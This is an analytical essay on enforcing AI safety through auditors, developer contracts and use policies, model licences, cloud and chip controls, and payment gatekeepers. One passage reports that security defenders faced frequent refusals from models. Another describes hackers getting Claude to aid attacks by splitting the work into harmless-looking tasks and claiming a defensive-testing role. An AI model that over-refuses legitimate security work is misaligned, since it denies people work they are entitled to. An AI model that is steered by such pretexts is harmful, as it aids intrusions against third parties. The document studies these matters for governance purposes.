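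Repeating a small share of audits can still be worthwhile if the threat of being rechecked makes the other auditors do better work. This requires that a bad result have consequences for the auditor, as it did in Gujarat. The second checker's income also shouldn't come from the auditors it checks. An accreditation body that competes for certification bodies' fees is tempted to be lenient with them, much as they are tempted to be lenient with their own clients.

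The chain of oversight can end when someone tests the checkers against a fact that none of them controls. In Gujarat, that fact was the amount of pollution in the water. For AI, a state agency could give each auditor a model with a dangerous behaviour planted in it and see which auditors find it. Hadfield and Clark propose something similar for drones, where the government would try to break into software that a private regulator had approved. An auditor that missed the planted behaviour could not excuse the failure by showing that it had followed procedure. However, the test would show only whether auditors can find the kinds of danger the agency had thought of.

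## Passing safety duties down by contract: licences, API terms and use policies

An auditor can examine how a developer builds and tests a model, but the developer's customers decide how to use it. Developers try to control that use by contract, mainly through an acceptable use policy, which lists what customers may not do with the service. Many customers build products for others, so developers also use flow-down clauses, which require customers to impose the same duties on their own users.

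### From the developer to the end user

Suppose a start-up builds a chemistry tutoring app on Claude, Anthropic's model, and buys its access through a reseller. The app's users have a contract with the start-up, the start-up has one with the reseller, and the reseller has one with Anthropic. If a user asks the app how to make a nerve agent, he breaks a rule he has probably never read. The rule binds him only if the reseller and the start-up each include it in the contracts with their own customers.

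Resellers usually pass on the developer's own wording. For example, Anthropic's terms for government sales through the reseller Carahsoft allow customers and their users to use Claude only in line with Anthropic's policies. Anthropic also limits who may resell Claude. Its *Claude Partner Network Agreement* gives companies that join the partner programme no right to resell Claude, and lets Anthropic expel a partner immediately for breaking the use policy in a way that creates a serious risk.

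Contracts differ in how much they require of the application maker. An archived version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* requires organisations that buy Claude for their staff to tell those staff that the use policy applies. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) require more for synthetic voices, where the customer must require its users to disclose that AI generated the speech. An old AWS customer agreement went further still, requiring the customer to ensure that all its users met the customer's own obligations and that its contract with each of them was consistent with the AWS agreement.

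Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits a request to Claude, including people who do so through another company's product. Those people may have no contract with Anthropic if they never accepted its terms. In practice, the policy reaches them because Anthropic holds that company responsible for everything that happens under its account.

### What the terms contain

Anthropic's use policy prohibits, among many other things, developing weapons, breaking into computers without permission, spreading false information about elections and tracking people without their consent. It also sets conditions for some permitted uses. For example, a bank that uses Claude to recommend refusing a loan must have a qualified person review the recommendation and must tell the applicant that AI was involved. These requirements protect the applicant, who did not choose the model and might not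 otherwise know that the bank uses one. Other rules, such as the ban on using Claude's answers to train another model without permission, protect Anthropic.

Anthropic monitors use and can warn a customer, slow its access or end it. Customers must also answer reasonable questions about who they are and how they use the service. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, with OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement for businesses.

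| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Duty towards end users | The customer and its users must follow the policies | The customer may not permit users to break the policies |
| Suspension | Anthropic may suspend the customer if it reasonably believes that the customer or a user broke the rules | OpenAI may ask the customer to suspend a user, do so itself if the customer fails to, or suspend a customer that breaks the rules |
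| Lawsuits by outsiders against the developer | The customer pays if the case concerns use that broke the policy | The customer pays if the case concerns use that broke the agreement, or the customer's application |
| General limit on what either side owes | Fees for the previous 12 months, but no limit on these payments for lawsuits | Much the same, with further exceptions such as gross negligence |

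An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal losses. Suppose a victim of the nerve agent wins $5 million from Anthropic in court. The start-up owes Anthropic the whole $5 million, even if it pays only $40,000 a year for access, unless Anthropic's own misconduct contributed to the harm. But if the start-up's assets are worth only $300,000, Anthropic can't recover more than that. The indemnity therefore gives the start-up a reason to watch its users, but that reason stops growing once the possible damage exceeds what it owns. The indemnity also gives the victim no new rights, because it only settles which company bears the loss if the victim wins under ordinary law.

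### Looser filters for vetted users

Developers train their models to refuse many requests about hacking and add filters that block others. These measures also hinder people whose job is to defend computers. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, a help page that Anthropic updated in October 2026, describes a programme with three levels of access for verified security professionals. Anthropic asks applicants to identify themselves and their organisation, describe their work and confirm that they have suitable security controls. Individual applicants can obtain only the defensive level. In an earlier version of the programme, Anthropic also required members to let it retain their data, which some business customers otherwise do not allow.

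OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. At the Blue level, OpenAI reduces refusals for defensive tasks such as analysing malicious software. The Red level adds specialised models for penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission). OpenAI introduced one of these models, GPT-5.6-Cyber, in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were facing frequent refusals at the time.

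Vetting changes the filters more than it changes the rules. Anthropic's policy already allows anyone to test a system, but only with the owner's permission. A vetted user who lies about having permission faces fewer technical obstacles, so the developer has to rely more on identity checks, monitoring and the threat of a ban. OpenAI acknowledges on its application page, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it does not expect vetting to prevent all misuse.

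### Why it matters who binds whom

Companies used flow-down clauses long before AI, often in codes of conduct for their supply chains. A clothing brand might require its suppliers to keep fire exits open and to demand the same of their subcontractors. AI developers instead impose such duties on their customers.

A developer that drops a customer loses the customer's fees, whereas a brand that drops a bad supplier can usually place the order elsewhere. If a customer pays $2 million a year and serving it costs $1.2 million, dropping it costs the developer $800,000 a year. This makes the developer most tempted to be lenient with its largest customers. The developer also has far more companies to watch, since a brand may have hundreds of direct suppliers while a large developer has many thousands of business customers, some with millions of users.

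A developer can often see what its customers do, because every request to a model it hosts passes through computers it controls. This is a big advantage over a clothing brand, which has to send auditors to the factory and may not even know which factory made its clothes. After a fire killed more than 100 workers at the Tazreen factory in Bangladesh in 2012, Walmart said that a supplier had subcontracted work there without authorisation.

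A developer can lose sight of how its model is used when another company sells access to it. When Google's cloud sold access to Claude in March 2024, Anthropic received data such as how much each customer used the model, but not customers' prompts or Claude's responses. A sudden rise in use might look suspicious, but Anthropic could not tell from it whether a customer was writing malicious software.

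### Models that anyone can download

Developers that let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, often attach a licence that restricts how the model can be used. Meta's Llama licence, for example, incorporates a use policy that bans using the models to develop weapons, and it requires anyone who passes a model on to include a copy of the licence. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users must also ask Meta for separate permission, a condition that hinders Meta's rivals more than it protects the public.

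Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) contain a stronger flow-down clause. The version for BLOOM, a language model that an international group of researchers released in 2022, requires anyone who distributes the model or a modified copy to include the same use restrictions as enforceable terms in their own agreements.

A downloaded model runs without sending requests to its developer, so the developer cannot monitor its use or withdraw access, whatever the licence says. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on a Llama model, although Meta's policy banned military use. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not switch the tool off.

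Restrictions can also disappear as a model moves from one company to the next. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences from 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing them, to 140,000 software projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In 35.5% of cases where developers built a model into an application, they dropped restrictive clauses and released the result under a more permissive licence. The researchers also built a prototype tool that they say can resolve 86.4% of licence conflicts in applications, so much of the problem may come from carelessness that software could correct.

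The losses add up over a longer chain. Suppose 1,000 copies of a model start with a ban on weapons development, and at each of three hand-overs, a third of the copies that still have the ban lose it. About 667 copies keep the ban after one hand-over, 444 after two and 296 after three, or about 30%. This assumes the hand-overs are independent, which they may not be, because careful companies might mostly deal with other careful companies. If a third of the copies lost the ban at the first hand-over and the rest never lost it, 67% would still have it at the end. Jewitt and colleagues' figure covers only the step from model to application, so it cannot show which pattern is closer to reality.

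The figure also doesn't measure how often people misuse models. Restrictive clauses can cover commercial use or attribution as well as safety, and a terrorist would ignore a weapons ban even if he saw it. Licence drift most affects honest application developers, who may unknowingly break a rule because an earlier company removed it from the licence.

### Would a court enforce the terms?

Even a licence that is passed on at every hand-over may be weak in court. Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue this in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), starting with copyright. A copyright owner can sue anyone who copies a work without permission, including people who never signed a contract. But American copyright requires a human author, and a model's weights come from an automated training process. Most of the model's answers also lack a human author. If copyright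 protects neither, the developer has little to license.

The developer could still sue for breach of contract, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and someone who gets a copy of a model from a stranger without the licence may not have agreed to anything. Federal copyright law can also override state contract claims that would create rights similar to copyright. In 2024 a federal judge in California rejected claims on this ground by the social network X, which had sued the data company Bright Data for copying public posts against X's terms. Henderson and Lemley think that similar reasoning could defeat some AI terms, and that bans on building rival models are even less likely to survive than bans on harmful uses. When they wrote, no developer had sought damages or a court order to enforce its terms.

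Another difficulty with relying on contract to prevent catastrophes is that damages for breach normally compensate the party that sues only for its own loss. If a customer helped cause an epidemic, the developer might have lost little more than some of its reputation, and the people who fell ill would have no contract to sue under.

Henderson and Lemley don't think every term should be enforceable. Restrictions can discourage honest research and protect developers from competition, so they would rather legislators decide which uses of AI to forbid. Legislation would also help with downloaded models, because a law against a dangerous use applies to people who never saw the licence.

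### Bans without a court

One reply to Henderson and Lemley is that a developer rarely needs a court to stop misuse of a model it hosts, because it can close the account. Anthropic's terms let it suspend access if it reasonably believes that someone broke the rules, and it owes the customer nothing for losses during the suspension. Either side can also end the contract without giving a reason, although Anthropic must give 30 days' notice.

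Developers use this power. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that it had banned a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. Two months later OpenAI said that since February 2024 it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its policies. In its *Usage policy update*, Anthropic explains that it added a section on attacks against computers and networks to address risks such as those described in its first misuse report, of March 2025.

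But bans often come after some of the damage has been done. In November 2025 Anthropic described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. The hackers split the work into harmless-looking tasks and told Claude they worked for a security firm doing defensive tests. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September and closed the group's accounts as it identified them over the next ten days, but the hackers had already broken into a few targets.

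Banned users can come back, too. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. Some of the accounts belonged to networks that replaced each account as soon as Anthropic closed it.

The developers write all of these reports themselves and include only the misuse they noticed and chose to publish. The 40 networks that OpenAI disrupted could be most of those that misused its models or a small fraction. To estimate the share, an outsider could run harmless test accounts that imitate criminals and count how many OpenAI closes, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings.

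### The Pentagon refuses Anthropic's terms

Ordinary customers have to accept a use policy as it stands, but a government may be able to negotiate or refuse. In early 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department were negotiating over a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic wanted to keep restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, but the department insisted on being able to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

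On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the government had historically reserved this label for foreign adversaries, and the designation required military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic. The dispute therefore threatened far more of Anthropic's business than the contract.

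Anthropic sued in March. Judge Rita Lin in California soon blocked the measures temporarily, and remarked that a department with real security concerns "could just stop using Claude", as The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims and blocked the designation permanently. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it in public. The government was expected to contest the ruling, according to Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). A narrower case over a different procurement rule was still pending in the federal appeals court in Washington when Fortune's *Judge* (2026) was published.

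The ruling protects a developer that publicly defends its terms, but it doesn't oblige anyone to accept them. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* notes that Lin wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier. OpenAI had signed its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the February measures. OpenAI said its agreement also respected limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the option of turning to a rival made it easier for the department to get an agreement it liked. Switching took time, though. The Week, citing the *Washington Post*, reported in March that the military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran because the model was so deeply embedded in its systems.

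Both of Anthropic's restrictions protected people who neither buy nor sell the model, and the company risked a great deal of money to keep those restrictions. This is strong evidence that a use policy can serve such people, at least when the developer's leaders care enough. The case also raises a democratic objection. The Pentagon argued that a private vendor should not dictate how the military operates, and voters have no say in who runs Anthropic. A law on surveillance or autonomous weapons would answer that objection and bind every supplier, so the Pentagon could not avoid it by switching models.

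Anthropic's current policy allows the company to agree to different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges that the remaining safeguards are adequate.

### OpenAI cuts off Cursor

Cursor, a popular coding tool, lets programmers choose among several companies' models. On 14 August 2026, Elon Musk's SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's parent for $60 billion. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would end Cursor's access to its models, with a proposed date of 12 November, and would not supply it with future ones.

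OpenAI said it could not trust Cursor's new owner, because Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, now part of SpaceX, had violated OpenAI's terms. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, xAI had used answers from OpenAI's models to train its own. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of breaking any rule. Their contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership, so it didn't need to prove that a new breach was likely.

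The cut-off was a mild sanction for Cursor. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of its user traffic, and Anthropic promised to increase its own supply. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that programmers could still use OpenAI's models inside Cursor through their own accounts or cloud providers such as Microsoft Azure. The same sanction would have been much more serious for an application maker that relied on OpenAI for 80% of its traffic.

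OpenAI also mentioned its responsibility for Astra, its next model, which had alarming hacking abilities. That concern is about outsiders, but the breach OpenAI cited was about competition, since xAI sells rival models. The two motives are hard to separate because the same clause lets OpenAI act on either. Truell complained that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", but nothing in the announcement suggests that OpenAI had promised neutrality. Lin had faulted the government for blacklisting Anthropic without giving it a chance to respond, but OpenAI, as a private supplier, owed Cursor only the notice their contract required.

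## Enforcing rules through cloud and chip suppliers

OpenAI could cut off Cursor because Cursor used OpenAI's models. OpenAI, like every frontier developer, in turn depends on suppliers of computing power. Companies that make or rent out chips could in principle refuse to supply a developer that ignores safety rules.

### Why computing power is a point of control

Unlike algorithms and datasets, which anyone can copy, a chip can only be in one place at a time. Heim, Fist and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that computing power is easier to control than the other inputs to AI because outsiders can detect large installations, and suppliers can measure how much each customer uses and cut off access.

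There are also few suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. TSMC had about 70% of the world market for contract chip manufacturing in mid-2025, according to the research firm TrendForce, and makes nearly all the leading AI chips. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's chips provided over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and that Google's and Amazon's own designs provided much of the rest. Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google received 29%, 20% and 13% of spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025.

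The largest training runs are hard to miss. Several American rules, including the Illinois law on audits, use 10²⁶ operations as their threshold. An Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, but developers might get only 34% of that in practice. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, 40,000 such chips would perform:

40,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.34 × 7.8 million ≈ 10²⁶ operations

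Heim and colleagues estimate that the same run would take around 60,000 chips, which seems high given the H100's published speed. Either way, very few customers place orders this large.

### Four jobs for a cloud provider

Heim and colleagues propose four roles in which cloud providers would help governments oversee frontier developers. They think providers could do most of this without reading customers' code or data.

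| Role | What the provider already sees or controls | What it would have to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Its buildings, hardware and network | Protect models from theft, under stricter standards than today's | Ordinary security stops opportunists but probably not a government's hackers |
| Record keeper | Names, payment details, internet addresses, and the chips and hours it bills for | Keep records that let investigators trace a model after an incident | Customers can give false identities |
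| Verifier | Power use, chip activity and traffic between machines | Check who the customer is, whether it is training a large model and how much computing power it uses | The provider can't tell what data went into the model or whether anyone tested it |
| Enforcer | Access to the hardware | Slow, pause or end the service | It can close an account but can't recognise one dangerous model among a customer's other work |

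Suppose a little-known company asks to rent 40,000 chips. The cloud provider would first run a know-your-customer check, like those banks use against money laundering, to identify the company and its ultimate owners. If the ownership looked suspicious, the provider might commission an intelligence report. It would then ask what the chips are for.

If a company tells its cloud provider that it is simulating the weather, the provider can check this against how the company is using the machines. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. Billing records also give an upper limit on the number of operations the chips could have performed. If the company's explanation doesn't match this evidence, the provider could demand a new one, suspend the work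 or tell a regulator. Governments could require providers to report every very large training run, or only suspected violations.

Automatic detection could miss some frontier training runs and raise many false alarms. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, software distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy, but under more uniform conditions than in a commercial cloud. Suppose a provider handles 2,000 large jobs a year, of which 20 are frontier training runs, and its software misclassifies 5% of each group. It would catch 19 of the 20 but also flag 99 other jobs. More than four in five alarms would be false, and a person would have to check every alarm.

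A customer could also split its training between providers, much as money launderers split large deposits into small ones. Providers could detect this by tracking both how fast a customer uses computing power and how much it uses in total, and by sharing information with each other.

More detailed checks would need new technology. Some chips have a protected area that could let a developer prove it had run a particular safety test without showing the provider its model. Heim and colleagues note that nobody had fully validated this method for commercial use.

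### What suppliers' own terms require

Cloud providers could take on some of these roles through their contracts, without new laws. Their acceptable use policies in force in 2025 did little of this. AWS barred customers from using its services "for any illegal or fraudulent activity" and from attacking other computers. Google Cloud had similar rules. Microsoft also prohibited uses in which a failure of the service could kill or seriously injure someone, unless the customer met its conditions for high-risk use.

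All three cloud providers had stricter policies for AI, but these mainly covered ready-made AI services. AWS, for example, banned customers from using its AI services to operate weapons that kill without human authorisation or control. A developer that rented bare chips to train its own model fell mostly under the provider's general policy, and none of the three general policies required it to report a large training run or test the finished model for dangerous abilities.

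Microsoft has shown that a cloud provider can enforce its terms without reading a customer's files. In August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft reviewed its own business records, found evidence that supported parts of the report, and disabled some of the unit's services the following month. But Microsoft acted only after journalists had discovered the use, and the *Guardian* reported that the unit planned to move the data to AWS.

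Nvidia's software licences mostly protect its business. The licence for GeForce, its cheaper line of chips for video games, states that the software is "not licensed for datacenter deployment", with an exception for blockchain processing. This pushes companies towards Nvidia's more expensive chips. The licence for CUDA, the software that programmers use to run calculations on Nvidia chips, restricts translating its output for competitors' chips. These clauses don't make AI safer, but they show that a chip maker can restrict how customers use hardware they have already bought.

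On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it will require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, a condition with a public purpose. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the software collects data from each server and sends it to Nvidia. On newer chips it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine.

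Nvidia judges a chip's location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a chip responds to a computer in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it can be at most 500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. That rules out Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. A slow response is much weaker evidence of location, because a busy network also causes delays.

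The software covers more than 100,000 chips, a small fraction of those Nvidia has sold. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it has not disclosed any penalties for customers that refuse to comply. Knowing where a chip is also does not reveal who is using it. eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations* makes the unconfirmed claim that Nvidia had also limited the share of chips that cloud companies could rent out for Chinese AI, which would address use directly.

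Nvidia acted under heavy political pressure. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer senators' questions about export controls three days later, and Congress was considering mandatory chip tracking. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called such tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could track the chips.

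### From a safety proposal to an export control

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for American cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report any that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Heim and colleagues recommended extending these checks to American developers, since their models could be just as dangerous. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalised the rules for cloud providers. California's legislature had passed a version of these checks that also covered domestic customers, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, SB 1047, in September 2024.

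In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that revived customer checks, this time to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they are not allowed to buy. Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China or Russia. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places.

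Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the supplier must ask who the data centre's customers are, and that a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. The rule also applies to chips already in use. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a data centre that later starts providing the restricted access needs its own licence, and those already providing it have 90 days to get one.

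Cloud companies abroad therefore have to keep records, verify customers and sometimes refuse them, as Heim and colleagues proposed. But the rule applies to customers based on where they come from, not how carefully they develop AI. Its threshold equals about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed earlier, 750 chips would need more than 12 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A Chinese company can therefore trigger the rule with far fewer chips than it would need to train a frontier model. An American company could rent 40,000 chips for a reckless experiment without triggering it.

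The rule may also be open to challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing power was outside its export rules. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority to regulate this but has not become law.

Congress may soon settle some of these questions. On 4 December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

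| Measure | What it does or would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BIS remote-access rule | Requires licences for large-scale computing services to restricted companies | In force since 19 November |
| Chip Security Act | Requires a way to track or check the location of advanced chips sent abroad | Cleared for the defence bill, not yet passed |
| AI Overwatch Act | Blocks sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and limits remote access | Cleared for the defence bill, not yet passed |
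| Match Act | Presses allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China | Cleared for the defence bill, not yet passed |
| Remote Access Security Act | Gives BIS explicit authority over remote access | Not law |
| Cloud Security Act | Lets cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department | Introduced in June 2026 |

The Cloud Security Act comes closest to orchestration because it relies on cloud providers that want to help. Josh Gottheimer, one of its sponsors, says in IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) that it would give companies the "legal clarity" to report bad actors.

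The Chip Security Act lets the Commerce Department choose the tracking method. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, objects that one option in the March version was "periodic" inspections, which need not be unannounced. The objection is sound, because TÜV Rheinland's announced visits gave PIP time to hide its industrial silicone, and a data centre could similarly borrow chips for the day of an inspection.

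### Could a supplier refuse a frontier developer?

None of these measures requires a cloud provider to stop serving an American developer that takes too many risks. The provider would have to do so voluntarily, and it often has a financial interest in the developer. Under an agreement of October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI, which promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by then, and Google owned about 14% of the company. Both sell computing power to Anthropic and develop models that compete with Claude.

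A hypothetical cloud provider sells a developer $10 billion of computing power a year, at a profit of $2.5 billion. It also owns 15% of the developer, which is worth $400 billion. If cutting off the developer reduced the developer's value by a fifth, the provider would lose $12 billion on its shares as well as the yearly profit. If the developer had annual sales of $40 billion and lost half its computing power for three months, it might lose $5 billion in sales and fall behind its competitors. The threat of a cutoff would therefore be serious if the developer believed it, but the developer has reason to doubt it because it knows how much the provider would lose.

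Heim and colleagues warn that a cloud provider and a developer with close ties have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both profit from rapid progress. They suggest outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and rules that keep the two companies sufficiently independent. A competing provider might instead cite safety as a reason to hurt a developer whose models outsell its own.

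A developer's options depend on which supplier refuses.

| Supplier that refuses | Developer affected | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | Move work to other providers, such as Oracle or AWS, with some delay |
| Amazon | Anthropic | Move work to Google or Microsoft, and adapt software written for Amazon's chips |
| Nvidia | Meta or xAI | Keep using the chips in their own data centres, but struggle to expand |
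| Google Cloud | Google's own AI teams | The question hardly arises, because supplier and developer are the same company |
| TSMC | Nearly all of them, through the companies that design their chips | Wait for another manufacturer to catch up |

TSMC has the most leverage of any supplier, but it is also the furthest removed from AI developers' conduct. It doesn't know which models its chips will train, and refusing to make Nvidia's chips in order to stop one reckless developer would also hurt thousands of harmless customers.

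Refusing to serve a developer would be more effective if all the big cloud providers did it, but an agreement among competitors to do so could violate antitrust law. A legal duty to refuse would avoid that problem and make the threat credible, since no provider could gain by taking over the customer. Without such a duty, a provider loses least by dropping a small start-up in which it owns no shares, and such a company is less likely to be training a frontier model.

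### How long the hold might last

Even a legal duty would become less effective as developers learn to do more with fewer chips. Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, a model that needs 40,000 chips today would need 5,000 in two years. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using only 2,048 Nvidia chips for the main training of its V3 model, released in December 2024.

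Defenders of compute controls can reply that the leading developers benefit from the same improvements. If those developers keep using the most computing power, new dangerous abilities should still appear first in the largest training runs, and governments would have some time to prepare before smaller developers caught up. Even on this view, the controls would only temporarily limit who can develop any particular ability. A regulator could lower the threshold every year, but it would then have to check many more ordinary customers.

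Smuggling could shorten that time. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally transferring $2.5 billion of servers and AI technology to China, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026). If the full amount were servers at $40,000 per chip, they would contain about 62,000 chips, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations if someone assembled them in one place. Location software would help find missing chips, but a smuggler can disconnect a chip from the internet. The supplier would then notice that the chip had stopped reporting but wouldn't know where it was.

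China is also building its own supply of AI chips. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than Nvidia, and China still cannot get ASML's most advanced machines. Supporters of the Match Act expect it to slow Chinese chipmaking further, according to *UPDATE 6-US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026). But the more often American suppliers refuse Chinese customers, the more reason those customers have to buy from Huawei, which has no duty to check them for the US government.

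## Enforcing rules through payment processors, app stores and hosting providers

Cloud and chip suppliers have the most leverage over companies that train large models. A company that sells an AI product to the public also needs payment processors to collect money, app stores to reach people's phones and hosting providers to keep its files online. These gatekeepers can punish a customer by refusing to serve it. In AI, they have used this power mostly against deepfake sexual images, which people make from ordinary photographs of someone who has not consented.

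### How a card network's rule reaches a website

Card networks such as Mastercard and Visa write rules for acquiring banks, which collect card payments on a merchant's behalf. The networks have no direct contract with most merchants, and many merchants reach an acquiring bank through a payment processor such as Stripe. Each company imposes the rules on the next, much like the flow-down clauses in AI contracts, so a rule that Mastercard wrote for banks can determine what a small website may sell.

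Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7 bans transactions that are illegal or that Mastercard believes may damage its reputation. If a merchant breaks the rule, Mastercard can fine the acquiring bank, which normally passes the fine on to the merchant. A bank that drops a merchant over a serious breach adds it to a shared database for five years. Other banks check this database before they accept a merchant, so a listed merchant may struggle to find another bank.

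App stores deal with developers directly. Apple and Google review an app before they list it and can remove it later. Sites that host AI models or code, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, usually publish whatever users upload and act when someone complains.

| Gatekeeper | Who decides | Usual evidence | What the company can do if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card network | Its compliance staff | Complaints, press reports and its own monitoring | Very little, because its contract is with a bank or processor |
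| Acquiring bank or processor | Its risk staff | The merchant's website and warnings from the network | Negotiate, or look for another processor |
| App store | Its reviewers | The app as submitted, and later complaints | Appeal to the store, or submit a changed version |
| Host of models or code | Its moderators | Mostly complaints from users and journalists | Appeal to the host, or upload the files elsewhere |

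### Pornhub in 2020

In December 2020 the *New York Times* columnist Nicholas Kristof wrote that the video site Pornhub hosted recordings of rape and child abuse. Six days later Mastercard and Visa stopped processing payments on the site. Pornhub then took down every video from an unverified uploader, though no court or regulator had ordered it to. This removed roughly ten million videos, most of its library.

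Mastercard adopted a general rule the following year. Banks that serve adult sites now have to make sure that those sites verify the age and identity of the people shown, review material before publishing it and deal with complaints within seven working days. The people in the videos are often neither buyers nor sellers, so a private rule can protect people outside the transaction when a gatekeeper fears for its reputation. Lawsuits added to that fear. In July 2022 an American judge refused to dismiss Visa from a case brought by a woman shown on Pornhub in a sexual video made when she was 13. Within days, Visa and Mastercard also suspended payments to the advertising business of Pornhub's owner.

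Pornhub survived all this. Most visitors watch for free, and the site earned money from advertisements and accepted cryptocurrency for subscriptions.

### Civitai loses its card payments

Civitai is a site where people share AI image models and small add-ons for them. Someone with enough photographs of a person can train an add-on that lets a model generate images of that person. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) explains that users could easily combine such an add-on with a model that generates pornography, although Civitai's guidelines banned the resulting images.

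According to *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Civitai's ban focused on what visitors could see on the site, such as example images. An add-on that imitated a real woman did not strictly break the rules if its example images showed her clothed. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a count of almost 35,000 deepfake add-ons and variants, most of them sexual.

In spring 2025 Civitai banned some adult content and tightened its rules on depicting real people to satisfy its card processor, but the processor dropped the site anyway. On 20 May, Civitai told users in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that the processor would leave in three days, then added that it had left a day early "without warning". Users could no longer buy Buzz, the site's currency, by card. Civitai promised to accept cryptocurrency and bank transfers within a week.

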